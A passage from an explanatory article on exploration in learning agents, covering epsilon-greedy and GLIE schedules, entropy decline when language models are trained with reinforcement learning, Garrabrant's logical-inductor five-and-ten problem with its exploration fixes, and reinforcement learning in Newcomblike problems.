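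Counting visits separately for each state prevents this. If ε = c/n, where n is the number of visits to the current state, the agent goes on from state 1 infinitely often and so visits state 2 infinitely often. The probability of exploring in state 2 now falls only when the agent is there, so the probabilities over those visits also sum to infinity, and the agent eventually goes on from state 2. The same reasoning extends to longer chains, one state at a time. With c = 0.9, the agent finds the reward of 10 within a million episodes in about 72 per cent of runs, and the proportion approaches 100 per cent as the episodes continue. With the shared clock, it stays at 36 per cent.

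More generally, suppose a reward lies behind D successive choices, each with m actions of which only one leads on, and the estimates favour a wrong action every time. With a shared schedule, the agent makes all D choices correctly in episode k with probability (εₖ/m)ᴰ. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, it is certain to find the reward only if the Dth powers of the schedule have an infinite sum:

ε₁ᴰ + ε₂ᴰ + ε₃ᴰ + … = ∞

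If εₖ falls as a power of k, it can fall no faster than k^(−1/D), where D is the number of choices. With two choices, this limit is 1/√k. With ten, it is k⁻⁰·¹, so the agent must still explore on about a quarter of its choices after a million episodes. Even with this much exploration, if each of the ten choices has two actions, the expected number of successes in a million episodes is only about 0.014.

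A designer who doesn't know D can use a schedule such as 1/ln k, starting from k = 3. This schedule eventually falls more slowly than any negative power of k, so the sum of its Dth powers is infinite for every D. A constant ε also meets this condition, but the agent then never becomes greedy.

The Technion notes include a chain of this kind, after Whitehead (1992), to show how slow constant exploration can be. The states run from 0 to N. One action moves the agent one state forward, the other sends it back to 0, and only state N gives a reward. Every estimate starts at 0, and the calculation assumes that the agent goes back unless it explores. If it moves forward with probability ε at each step, each attempt reaches state N with probability εᴺ, so the expected number of attempts is (1/ε)ᴺ. With ε = 0.05 and N = 20, that is about 10²⁶.

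### The 1/k rule in course notes

Several university courses teach the shared-clock version as an example of GLIE. Painter and Brunskill set ε to one over the episode number. Tulane's *Model-Free Control* slides, adapted from a course by David Silver, also set ε to 1/k after the kth episode, in an algorithm called GLIE Monte Carlo control. Chi (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, states without proof that epsilon-greedy is GLIE when εₖ = 1/k and doesn't mention a separate count for each state.

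These courses go on to state theorems that the estimates converge if the policy is GLIE. The chain is consistent with those theorems, but it is a counterexample to the claim that an exploration rate of 1/k in episode k always makes a policy GLIE.

The rule does work when the agent reaches every state often enough whatever it chooses. For example, in a problem with one state, every episode is a visit to that state, so the number of visits equals the number of episodes. The rule also works if chance moves the agent around enough that, in every episode, it has at least some fixed positive probability of reaching each state. The agent then doesn't need a chain of exploratory choices to reach any state, and D is 1.

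Other notes avoid the problem. Technion's notes give both of Singh and colleagues' schedules with per-state counts. Czech Technical University's *Reinforcement Learning 3* (2019) also recommends a different ε for each state, but only because it is "more practical". With a 1/k schedule, whether k is counted per state or globally can determine whether the agent explores infinitely often.

### Exploration in trained systems

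Large reinforcement learning systems have rarely followed a GLIE schedule. DeepMind's deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games from screen images in the 2010s, used epsilon-greedy exploration in which ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of training and then stayed at 0.1. Like any constant ε, this kept the agent exploring but stopped it from becoming greedy. The GLIE theorem wouldn't have applied anyway, because the agent used a neural network instead of a lookup table.

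Reinforcement learning of language models usually has no separate exploration rule. The state is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the policy is a softmax over the whole vocabulary. In training, the model samples several answers to a problem from this policy, and a program scores them. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in answers that scored above average more likely and the tokens in the other answers less likely. All exploration comes from the randomness of the sampling, and the training itself determines how fast that randomness fades.

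A softmax gives every token a positive probability, but as with 2⁻ⁿ, that doesn't guarantee the model will keep trying each one. Solutions that need several unlikely tokens are rarer still. If a correct solution depends on three tokens that the model picks with probability 0.05 each, the model finds it about once in 8,000 answers. If training on other answers halves each probability, the rate falls to about once in 64,000.

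Researchers usually measure the remaining randomness by the *entropy* of the policy. For a single choice with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 choice has 0.33 and a 99–1 choice has 0.056. A policy that always picks the same token has an entropy of zero.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured average entropy per token while training 11 open models from four families. The models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters and trained on mathematics and coding problems with answers that a program could check. The researchers used no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the original model. Over runs of 2,400 steps, 73 per cent of the drop in entropy came in the first 200 steps and 94 per cent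 in the first 800. Most of the improvement on held-out problems also came early, with 76 per cent in the first 200 steps and 93 per cent in the first 800.

Cui and colleagues found that the curve R = −a·e^H + b fitted the relation between entropy H and score R, with a and b depending on the model and the data. For one family of models, they fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict scores over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. The curve implies a maximum score of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy falls to zero.

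They trace the fall in entropy to training that reinforces choices the model is already likely to make. Raising the probability of a token that led to a good score concentrates the policy if the token was already likely, and spreads it out if the token was unlikely. Throughout training, likely tokens led to good scores more often than unlikely ones, so entropy kept falling. This feedback loop resembles the one that keeps the greedy agent choosing action A, except that the model's likely choices are often right, at least early on. That would explain why its scores rise fastest while its entropy is falling fastest.

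The pattern isn't universal. Cui and colleagues note that researchers have seen entropy behave differently with other models or other kinds of training data. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) compared several training algorithms on competition mathematics and AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by using software tools, with models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. Training with GRPO, a common algorithm that used each batch of answers twice in this study, reduced the model's entropy by nearly 90 per cent. RLOO, which used each batch only once, reduced it considerably less.

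Rounding also had a large effect on exploration. Algorithms such as GRPO stop raising a token's probability once the ratio of its new probability to its old one reaches a cap. Petrenko and colleagues show that rounding the logarithms of these probabilities to a common 16-bit format makes the ratios look too large on average, so good but unlikely tokens hit the cap too early. When they corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, the entropy of DAPO, a GRPO variant, rose during training on AppWorld instead of collapsing. They suggest that some earlier reports of collapse may reflect numerical precision rather than a fundamental property of the algorithms.

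They also tested whether a model with little entropy left could still learn something new. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on one task, then continued training its best version on the other, and averaged the results over three runs. After training with GRPO, the model did much worse on the second task than after training with methods that preserved entropy. This tests exploration more directly than the fitted curve does, because the experimenters changed the training method and observed the effect. But the methods also differ in how they update the model, so lost entropy may not explain the whole gap.

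These measurements cannot show whether a model satisfies the infinite-exploration condition, because the condition concerns the probability of each action in each state, while the reported entropy is an average over many tokens and problems. An average of 0.056 could mean that every token is a 99–1 choice, or that 8 per cent of tokens are even choices between two options and the rest are certain. Even when the average is high, the probability of a token that begins a better solution could be approaching zero.

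Even the exact entropy in one state wouldn't show whether the agent keeps trying an action forever. If the action's probability falls as 1/n, the agent tries it infinitely often, and if it falls as 1/n², it doesn't. Entropy tends to zero in both cases. The difference is whether the probabilities add up to infinity over an endless run, and Cui and colleagues' runs end after 2,400 steps.

The condition is also a poor fit for language models, because a state is an entire text and most texts never recur, so a model can't try every token infinitely often in each state. It generalises from one text to others through its shared weights, which the lookup-table proof doesn't cover.

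A GLIE policy also loses its entropy as it converges to the best action, so low entropy alone doesn't show that exploration stopped too soon. *Long-MDR* (2026), which describes the training of a research agent, therefore treats a sustained fall in entropy as a collapse only if the reward has also stopped improving. Training then resumes from a version of the model from before the collapse, with a lower learning rate and a stronger *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping the policy random. The reward may still have stopped improving for another reason, such as the model having found the best solution it can reach.

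By that standard, a fall in entropy doesn't by itself establish a collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports such a fall, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps in a single run of a search agent.

Petrenko and colleagues prefer to control entropy throughout training. One of their methods compares the policy's current entropy with its starting level, then doubles or halves the strength of a correction to bring it back. Like the deep Q-network's floor on ε, this keeps exploration from fading. But the controller adjusts average entropy, so unlike the floor, it doesn't guarantee any particular action a minimum probability.

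## How a logical inductor can keep a false belief about an untaken action

A logical inductor's prices can stay wrong about an action the agent never takes. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows this with a version of the choice between 5 and 10.

On round n, his agent outputs either the number 5 or the number 10. Call the output Aₙ. The agent's utility Uₙ is Aₙ/10, so it gets 0.5 for outputting 5 and 1 for outputting 10. Its source code compares two conditional expectations, both calculated from the inductor's prices on that round:

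- If E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) is greater than E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), output 5.
- Otherwise, output 10.

Garrabrant describes a logical inductor that leads the agent to settle on outputting 5. One would hope that the agent eventually outputs 10 every time, since this problem has no noise and no later states to plan for.

### Bets that lapse

The construction relies on conditional contracts. Suppose a contract on 10 has a price of q. If the agent outputs 10, the buyer pays q dollars and receives Uₙ dollars. If the agent outputs 5, no money changes hands. The price is therefore the market's estimate of the agent's utility if it outputs 10.

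Traders in a logical inductor can only buy and sell shares in sentences, but they can combine these trades into conditional contracts, as Sam Eisenstat notes in a comment on Garrabrant's post. If the only possible utilities for outputting 10 were 0 and 1, a trader could buy one such contract at price q by buying one share of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" and selling q shares of "Aₙ = 10".

| Outcome | Share bought | Shares sold | Net result |
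|---|---|---|---|
| Output 10, utility 1 | 1 | −q | 1 − q |
| Output 10, utility 0 | 0 | −q | −q |
| Output 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two trades cost nothing overall if q is the price of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" divided by the price of "Aₙ = 10". That ratio is the conditional probability the agent uses to make its choice.

### The enforcing trader

Now suppose that one trader, the *enforcing trader*, starts with most of the money in the market. On every round it trades contracts on 5 to hold their price near 0.5, which is correct, and sells contracts on 10 to hold their price near 0, although the correct price is 1.

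A simplified market shows how the enforcing trader can keep the price of contracts on 10 too low. The enforcing trader has 99 dollars, and the other traders, who correctly value these contracts at one dollar, have 1 dollar between them. At a price of q, the enforcing trader offers to sell 99q contracts and the others want to buy 1 − q. Supply equals demand at q = 0.01. The agent compares 0.5 with 0.01 and outputs 5, so every contract on 10 lapses. The enforcing trader still has 99 dollars and the others still have 1, so the same thing happens in the next round.

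The trader needs its money back in time for that next round. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm for building a logical inductor scales down each trader's orders so that it can't lose more than its budget in any outcome consistent with the theorems proved so far. Until the deductive process proves what the agent did on round n, an output of 10 remains possible, and the enforcing trader must keep money in reserve for it. Garrabrant therefore assumes that the deductive process computes Aₙ and Uₙ in time for round n + 1. If it takes longer, the trader can use the same strategy on a sparser sequence of rounds, each of which is over before the next one begins.

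The trader also has to keep the price of "Aₙ = 10" above zero. By convention, Garrabrant and colleagues set a conditional probability to 1 when its condition has a price of zero, so 10 would then look as good as possible and the agent would output it. But the trader can let this price shrink so quickly from round to round that its total cost stays small.

The other traders can't make enough money elsewhere to outbid the enforcing trader. In the standard algorithm, the traders' budgets add up to 2 dollars, and the prices keep their combined profit below 1 dollar. If an enforcing trader with 99 dollars joins them and loses nothing, the rest can never have more than 3 dollars between them. In the simplified market, 3 dollars would raise the price of a contract on 10 to only about 0.03.

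### Why the criterion allows it

The logical induction criterion forbids only exploitation, in which a trader's possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. Suppose 10 is the better output and a trader buys one contract on it every round at 0.01. While a round is undecided, the contract might gain 99 cents or lose 1 cent. Once the agent outputs 5, the contract gains and loses nothing, so even after a million such rounds the trader has made no money from its correct bets.

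The trader could raise its stakes by buying n contracts on round n. Its possible gains would then be unlimited, but so would its possible losses, unless a theorem had already ruled out a utility of 0 for outputting 10. It would therefore still not count as exploiting the market. The false belief can persist because the criterion only removes errors that a trader can profit from correcting.

The criterion also allows such an unequal distribution of money. The proof that the algorithm works adds up the orders of all the efficiently computable traders, giving each a positive weight. If any one of them could exploit the market, so could the weighted sum, and the algorithm chooses prices that the sum can't exploit. This argument works for any positive weights as long as the total budget is finite. The starting wealth therefore acts as a kind of prior, and the algorithm can satisfy the criterion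 even if its designer chooses a bad one.

Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on conditioning does not rule out false beliefs about untaken actions. They prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence produces prices that are again a logical inductor, for the original theory with that sentence added. But if the original theory can refute the sentence, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. No consistent way of valuing the traders' shares then remains, so no trader can count as exploiting the market, and almost any prices qualify as a logical inductor. The paper acknowledges this gap, giving the example of asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. It points out that a deterministic agent faces the same kind of question when it considers outputs it won't give.

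The construction shows that some logical inductors fail, but it doesn't show that a typical one does. A commenter, William_S, asked whether the wealthy trader represents the fundamental difficulty. Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to do something like worst-case analysis. He expects the problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, though he calls that a difficult question.

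### Exploration makes the trader pay

Garrabrant's repair is to add two exploration rules in front of the comparison, using a small fixed number ε:

1. If the price of "Aₙ = 5" is below ε, output 5.
2. If the price of "Aₙ = 10" is below ε, output 10.
3. Otherwise, compare the conditional expectations as before.

The program is still deterministic because it uses its own prices instead of a coin toss. Suppose the enforcing trader keeps the agent on 5. If the price of "Aₙ = 10" stayed below ε, the agent would output 10 every time, and anyone could spend less than ε on a share that paid a dollar. If the price stayed well above ε, the agent would keep outputting 5, and anyone could profit by selling shares. The price therefore has to stay close to ε, and the agent outputs 10 on roughly a fraction ε of rounds, provided that the prices can't predict which rounds those will be.

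On an exploration round, the contracts on 10 no longer lapse. Each one pays its buyer a full dollar, and the enforcing trader loses 99 cents on every contract that it sold at 0.01. In the simplified market, suppose that both sides always trade in proportion to the money they have left. The price of a contract on 10 then changes as follows:

| Exploration rounds so far | Enforcing trader's money | Others' money | Price of a contract on 10 |
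|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $99.00 | $1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | $98.02 | $1.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | $96.12 | $3.88 | 0.04 |
| 4 | $86.14 | $13.86 | 0.14 |
| 6 | $61.95 | $38.05 | 0.38 |
| 7 | $47.35 | $52.65 | 0.53 |

After seven exploration rounds, the price exceeds 0.5 and 10 becomes the greedy action. With ε = 0.01, this takes about 700 rounds. The enforcing trader could stop selling to save its money, but then the other traders would bid the price up towards 1 and the agent would switch sooner.

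Garrabrant states without proof that the exploring agent converges to outputting 10 on all but an ε proportion of rounds. More precisely, he says that the *lower density* of outputting 5 is at most ε. The lower density is the lowest level to which the share of 5s among the first n outputs keeps returning as n grows. If it is at most 0.01, the share keeps returning to about 1 per cent or less. Taken literally, this allows long stretches in between when the share is higher.

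If the agent outputs 10 on 99 per cent of rounds, its average utility is 0.995. *A difficulty with density zero exploration*, a later post on the same problem, agrees that a fixed ε stops the enforcing trader. *Density Zero Exploration* proposes reducing the exploration rate toward zero so that the agent doesn't keep losing utility to exploration at a constant rate. It credits the idea to Garrabrant.

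### Why a positive probability is not enough

William_S suggested a gentler remedy, in which the designer would bring in traders for each decision with enough money to keep the probability of every action at ε or higher. The agent would then start each decision thinking that it might take any of its actions, but nothing would force it to take them. He hoped this would make the enforcing trader lose its wealth.

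Eisenstat answered that it wouldn't, because a conditional contract costs its seller nothing unless the condition comes true. Suppose the new traders hold the price of "Aₙ = 10" at 0.05, and the enforcing trader holds the price of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" at 0.0005. The conditional estimate is still 0.01, so the agent still outputs 5 and the contracts still lapse. Only the new traders lose money. They pay 5 cents for each share of "Aₙ = 10", which then becomes worthless, so they would need new funds every round.

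The suggestion fails for a logical inductor because a price of 0.05 is only a forecast of what a deterministic program will output. The program can output 5 on every round no matter how high the forecast for 10 is, and the forecast for 10 will then have been wrong. The suggestion would work in reinforcement learning, where a softmax agent that gives an action a probability of 0.05 takes it on about one visit in twenty.

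### Could proofs replace exploration?

Some earlier agents in this literature chose actions by searching for proofs instead of consulting prices. Garrabrant regards their *spurious counterfactuals* as another form of the same problem. Such an agent might prove "if I output 10, my utility is 0" and therefore output 5. The proved sentence is then true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. The corresponding repair is the *chicken rule*, which makes the agent take any action it can prove it won't take. If its proofs are sound, the agent never proves that it won't take an action.

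The commenter cousin_it objected that agents of this type don't need the chicken rule if they have a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. Cousin_it took this to suggest that the trouble with untaken actions comes from approximating an ideal agent with limited computation, not from the ideal itself.

Eisenstat agreed that the five-and-ten problem can be solved without exploration. It would be enough for the inductor's prices to obey the rules of propositional logic exactly and to equal 1 for every sentence already proved. Since Uₙ is defined as Aₙ/10, the deductive process can easily prove "if Aₙ = 10, then Uₙ = 1". The sentences "Aₙ = 10" and "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" then have exactly the same price. Their ratio is 1 however small that price is, so the agent outputs 10.

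An ordinary logical inductor only has to make the difference between the two prices go to zero in the limit. When both prices are tiny, that difference can be very small while their ratio is still far from 1.

But Eisenstat added that the example was only meant to illustrate problems in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action would yield and has to generalise from experience instead. Suppose that the utility of outputting 10 came from a program that would always return 1 but took a thousand rounds to run. On round n, no known proof would rule out a utility of 0, so even an inductor that respected every known proof could give 10 a low estimate. Evidence against that estimate would have to come from earlier rounds on which the agent output 10, and an agent that never explores may have none. Eisenstat thought it would be interesting if more ideas carried over from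 the proof-based setting, but he expected the inductive setting to need new ones.

### Two ways of taking the same action

Garrabrant also points out that an agent that makes many decisions and explores at a fixed rate will sometimes take a disastrous action just to explore. With ε = 0.001, it would take such an action about a thousand times in a million decisions.

He considers another problem more serious. The agent can now output 10 either because 10 has the higher estimate or because an exploration rule required it. The consequences may differ between these cases, in particular because other parties may be able to predict a deliberate choice but not an exploratory one.

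To show this, he changes the utility to

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000

where Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) is the inductor's own price for "Aₙ = 5". The agent still gains a little by outputting 10, but it gains far more if the market expects it to output 5. This is essentially *Newcomb's problem*, a thought experiment in which a predictor rewards people whom it expects to pass up a small sure gain.

With ε = 0.01, an agent that outputs 5 on 99 per cent of rounds gets about (5 + 99)/1000 = 0.104 on those rounds. When it explores by outputting 10, the price is the same because the exploration wasn't predicted, so the agent gets 0.109. It learns that 10 is better by 0.005 and switches. The price of "Aₙ = 5" then falls to about 0.01, and the agent's usual utility drops to (10 + 1)/1000 = 0.011. Exploring doesn't reveal the mistake, because outputting 5 on an exploration round yields only 0.006.

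The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Garrabrant considers an agent whose opponent has similar computing power and tries to imitate the agent. The opponent can't predict the agent's exploratory defections, so they pay off and the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too, but the agent's choice in exploration rounds still appears unrelated to the opponent's.

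## Why exploration must be unpredictable to the agent's own beliefs

If the agent explored on a fixed schedule instead of using Garrabrant's rule, it could output 10 on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and take the greedy action on all the remaining rounds. It would explore infinitely often but could still output 5 on those remaining rounds forever.

The calendar is part of the agent's source code, so any trader can work out in advance which rounds are for exploration. The enforcing trader, whose bets keep 10 looking bad, stays out of the market on those rounds. On all other rounds it holds down the price of contracts on 10 as before, so the agent outputs 5 and the contracts lapse. In the first million rounds the agent outputs 10 only twenty times, and its average utility is 0.50001.

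Those twenty good results don't help because a logical inductor has no single estimate for the output 10. "A₈ = 10" and "A₉ = 10" are different sentences with different prices, and on round 9 the agent consults only the prices for round 9. The other traders may conclude from round 8 that 10 is a good output, but the enforcing trader outbids them on round 9, and no payout ever proves that trader wrong.

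*Density Zero Exploration* concludes that exploration must happen infinitely often on every infinite set of rounds that a trader can pick out. It takes these to be the efficiently computable sets, such as the even rounds or the rounds that aren't powers of two. This is slightly too narrow, because a trader can also choose rounds based on prices, for example by betting only when the market price implies that exploration is unlikely. The definitions in *Logical Induction* cover both kinds of selection.

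### Which rounds a trader can pick out

A *weighting* gives each round n a number wₙ between 0 and 1. If every weight is 0 or 1, the weighting picks out a set of rounds, and fractional weights pick out a fuzzy set. Garrabrant and colleagues call a weighting *divergent* if its weights add up to infinity, which excludes finite sets. They call it *generable* from the market if an efficient program can write down, for each round, a formula that computes the weight from the prices so far and is continuous in those prices. For example, a weight could be 0 when some price is at most 50 cents and rise linearly to 1 at 51 cents. Traders' orders must be continuous in the same way, so generable weightings describe the patterns in which traders can bet.

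Now take a sequence of sentences that the deductive process can each prove or refute, such as "the agent explores on round n". Let Tₙ be 1 if the nth sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The sequence is *pseudorandom with frequency p*, relative to the traders, if for every generable divergent weighting

(w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + … + wₙTₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) → p

In other words, no trader can select rounds in which exploration is more or less common in the long run. The powers-of-two calendar fails this test because exploration has frequency 1 in the power-of-two rounds and 0 in the rest.

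Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p, and an efficient program can generate it, then the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p. If exploration is pseudorandom with a frequency of 0.01, the market eventually prices it at about one cent on every round. The price then doesn't fall well below one cent on any late round, as it would if the market could predict that the agent won't explore.

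The definition implies that no trader can pick out an infinite set of rounds free of exploration, because the ratio for that set would be 0 instead of 0.01. Suppose exploring means outputting 10, and the enforcing trader sells wₙ contracts on 10 at a price of 0.01 on round n. On each exploration round it loses 99 cents per contract. In the long run, these losses average about 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 dollars for every contract it sells, whichever rounds it chooses. A fortune of 99 dollars would last for about 10,000 contracts.

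Pseudorandomness is more than the agent strictly needs. Another theorem, *unbiasedness from feedback*, assumes nothing about how the true sentences are distributed. It concerns the average gap between price and truth on the selected rounds, where Pₙ is the price of the nth sentence on day n:

(w₁(P₁ − T₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ − Tₙ)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → 0

This holds if a program can compute the outcome of each selected round before the next one arrives. More exactly, the selected rounds must all lie among f(1), f(2), f(3), ... for some increasing function f. It must be possible to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), and the truth of the sentence for round f(n) in time at most a constant multiple of f(n + 1). If exploration has an average price of one cent on such rounds, the agent must therefore explore on 1 per cent of them.

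Without prompt feedback, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only *recurring unbiasedness*, which means that the average gap repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero but may move away in between.

### A source of randomness that traders cannot compute

An agent can explore unpredictably by consulting something that looks random to every trader. Coin tosses would work with probability one. The basic theory can't include them because a program must be able to list all the axioms, but Garrabrant and colleagues mention a variant in which the market receives one random bit each day.

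A deterministic agent could use the digits of π instead. It might explore on round n if the two digits starting at position 2ⁿ are both 7, which should happen on about 1 per cent of rounds. With known methods, computing those digits takes exponential time, which is too long for any trader but possible for an agent with much more computing time. Digits near position n wouldn't work, because a trader has time to compute them, so exploration would be as predictable as if it followed a calendar. Garrabrant and colleagues' example of an unpredictable digit lies at a position given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the agent couldn't compute the digit in time to act either.

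This approach relies on an assumption that nobody has proved, namely that no efficient trader can find a pattern in those digits.

### Taking the action that the market does not expect

The second way is Garrabrant's rule, under which his agent takes an action whenever the price of its taking that action falls below ε. This rule needs no outside source of randomness and no assumption about π. In its simplest form, with ε equal to one half, the agent goes left if it thinks it will probably go right, and otherwise goes right, so any confident forecast it makes of its own behaviour turns out to be false.

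For a fixed ε, a short-selling argument proves that the action must keep occurring. Suppose that the agent outputs 10 only finitely often. After the last time, it outputs 5 on every round, so the price of "Aₙ = 10" must be at least ε on each of them, since a lower price would have triggered the rule. (Garrabrant's agent checks the price of "Aₙ = 5" first, and if that is below ε it outputs 5 without checking the price of 10. But the two prices add up to nearly 1 on late rounds, so the price of 10 is then well above ε anyway.) A trader can now do the following:

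1. Wait until the agent has output 10 for the last time.
2. Sell one share of "Aₙ = 10" for at least ε.
3. Wait until the deductive process refutes the sentence, which makes the share worthless, and keep the money.
4. Go back to step 2.

The trader never has more than one unsettled share, so it never risks more than a dollar. With ε = 0.01, it gains at least 1,000 dollars in 100,000 sales, and its gains have no upper limit. It therefore exploits the market, which is impossible if the market is a logical inductor. So the agent must output 10 infinitely often.

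The criterion rules out exploitation by every efficient trader, including the one whose program happens to contain the right starting date, so the trader doesn't need to detect when the last output of 10 has happened.

The argument also works if the trader sells only on rounds that aren't powers of two, or on any other infinite set it can pick out. If the agent stopped outputting 10 on that set, the trader would make the same unlimited profit there. The rule therefore makes the agent explore on every set of rounds where an enforcing trader might try to bet, which the calendar couldn't do. Slow settlement doesn't change this, because the trader may have to wait a thousand rounds between sales but still earns at least ε on each one. *A difficulty with density zero exploration* explains that waiting stops working if ε shrinks.

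While 5 remains the greedy action, "Aₙ = 10" is true exactly when its own price is below ε. Garrabrant and colleagues study such sentences as probabilistic versions of the liar paradox and prove that the price converges to the threshold. In their analogy, a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you are to assign this very claim a probability below 80 per cent at ten tomorrow morning. If you become confident that the claim is true, it becomes false, and if you become confident that it is false, it becomes true. The only stable belief is so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it above or below.

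With ε = 0.01, the agent's output might depend on whether the price is 0.0099999 or 0.0100001. Traders can't exploit such a small difference, because their orders must vary continuously with the price, while the agent's rule has a sharp threshold. They also can't compute the price in advance. A trader that could would know which of these sentences were true, and could make unlimited profits by buying those and selling the false ones. So no efficient program can compute a logical inductor's prices. Whether the agent uses the self-prediction rule or the digits of π, it therefore acts on the result of a computation that is too slow for any trader.

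### Going left or right

The rule also works when payoffs are noisy. Suppose going left always wins, going right wins half the time, and no trader can predict when going right would win. Without exploration, an enforcing trader could keep the agent going right forever.

With the rule added for both directions and ε = 0.01, an agent whose greedy action is right goes left whenever the price of its going left drops below one cent, and it wins every time it does. Those wins bankrupt the enforcing trader and make left the greedy action. The agent then goes right only when the rule requires it. If that happens on 1 per cent of rounds, the agent wins 99.5 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent.

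However, the exploration rounds may be very unevenly spaced, because unpredictable choices don't have to be independent from one round to the next. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with sentences arranged in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a block are all true if a certain very distant digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. If nobody can compute these digits in time, 50 cents is the right price for each sentence. But the latest complete block always contains about 90 per cent of all the sentences so far, so the overall share of true sentences is above 90 per cent after some blocks, below 10 per cent after others, and never settles.

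An agent's exploration could bunch together in a similar way if traders learn the outcomes late. If they learned them promptly, they would notice that a block of exploration had begun and bet that it would continue. The earlier estimate of 700 rounds to overcome the enforcing trader holds only if the exploration rounds are evenly spaced. Recurring unbiasedness implies only that the share of exploration rounds keeps returning to near ε, which fits Garrabrant's claim about the lower density.

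### The hidden assumption in reinforcement learning

The powers-of-two calendar would work for a reinforcement learner that uses a table of estimates to choose between 5 and 10. Trying B once, on round 1, would make B the greedy action from then on. The agent has only one estimate of B, so whatever it learns on an exploration round applies to every other round.

This is safe because a Markov decision process assumes that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the action. B yields the same reward whether the agent chose it greedily, by tossing a coin or by following a calendar, and whether or not anyone expected the choice. In the convergence proof of Singh and colleagues, the expected reward is R(s, a), which doesn't depend on the agent's policy.

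Garrabrant's variant of Newcomb's problem violates the assumption because the agent's utility depends mostly on whether the market expects it to output 5. His agent settles on 10 partly because its exploration is unpredictable. An exploratory output never changes what the market expected, so the agent can't learn from it what reliably outputting 5 would be worth.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what ordinary reinforcement learners do in such cases. It defines a *Newcomblike decision process* as a Markov decision process in which rewards and transitions may also depend on the agent's policy. One example is a self-driving car that chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so careful driving looks good. But if the car is always careful and other drivers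 know it, they cut it off, and its journeys take much longer than the experiment suggested.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can take one box or two. If its policy takes one box with probability x, then taking one box pays 10 with probability x and otherwise nothing. Taking both boxes pays 5 more in either case. The average reward works out as

x · 10x + (1 − x)(5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x

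so the best policy always takes one box and earns 10, and the worst always takes both and earns 5. For any given policy, however, an exploratory choice of both boxes pays 5 more than an exploratory choice of one.

Bell and colleagues study learners that become greedy in the limit and whose estimates become accurate for any policy they converge to. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges, the limiting policy must be *strongly ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes has the highest expected reward of all actions, given that the agent is following that policy. Otherwise some other action would have a higher estimate, and the greedy agent would switch to it. They also show that tabular Q-learning and SARSA meet the accuracy condition, given suitable step sizes, infinite exploration, and an environment that responds continuously to the policy.

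In their Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, so a GLIE agent that converges in this problem converges to the worst policy available. If the agent doesn't have to keep exploring, the theorem requires only that the actions it takes be equally good, which is true of any policy that always takes the same action. An agent that stopped exploring early might then keep taking one box forever, earning 10 each time, which infinite exploration rules out.

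A learner may also fail to converge. In *Death in Damascus*, another puzzle from decision theory, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent does. The agent gets 10 if it avoids him and 0 if it doesn't. The only strongly ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city half the time. An epsilon-greedy agent whose ε shrinks to zero always strongly favours one city, so it can never converge to an even mixture.

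Softmax agents can do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, so the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The agents converged reliably if the softmax temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which softmax agents of this kind almost surely don't converge. The only ratifiable policy there is an even mixture, and learning pushes the agent away whenever it comes close to that mixture.

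Even the long-run share of each action may not converge. Bell and colleagues had an epsilon-greedy agent play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copied its probabilities, with a loss counting ten times as much as a win. In all five runs they show, the agent switched between moves in ever longer cycles. They believe the shares never converge but have not proved it.

There are some proven limits on the actions' shares when these converge. For one-state problems and agents that become greedy, any actions that keep a positive share must be equally good when the agent takes each of them all the time. Another result, similar to the powers-of-two failure, is that a better action can keep a low estimate despite infinite exploration if the agent tries it mainly when its policy is far from its usual one, because the environment is then responding to the unusual policy. When rewards depend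 on the policy, the timing of exploration therefore also matters.

### Exploring from an earlier belief state

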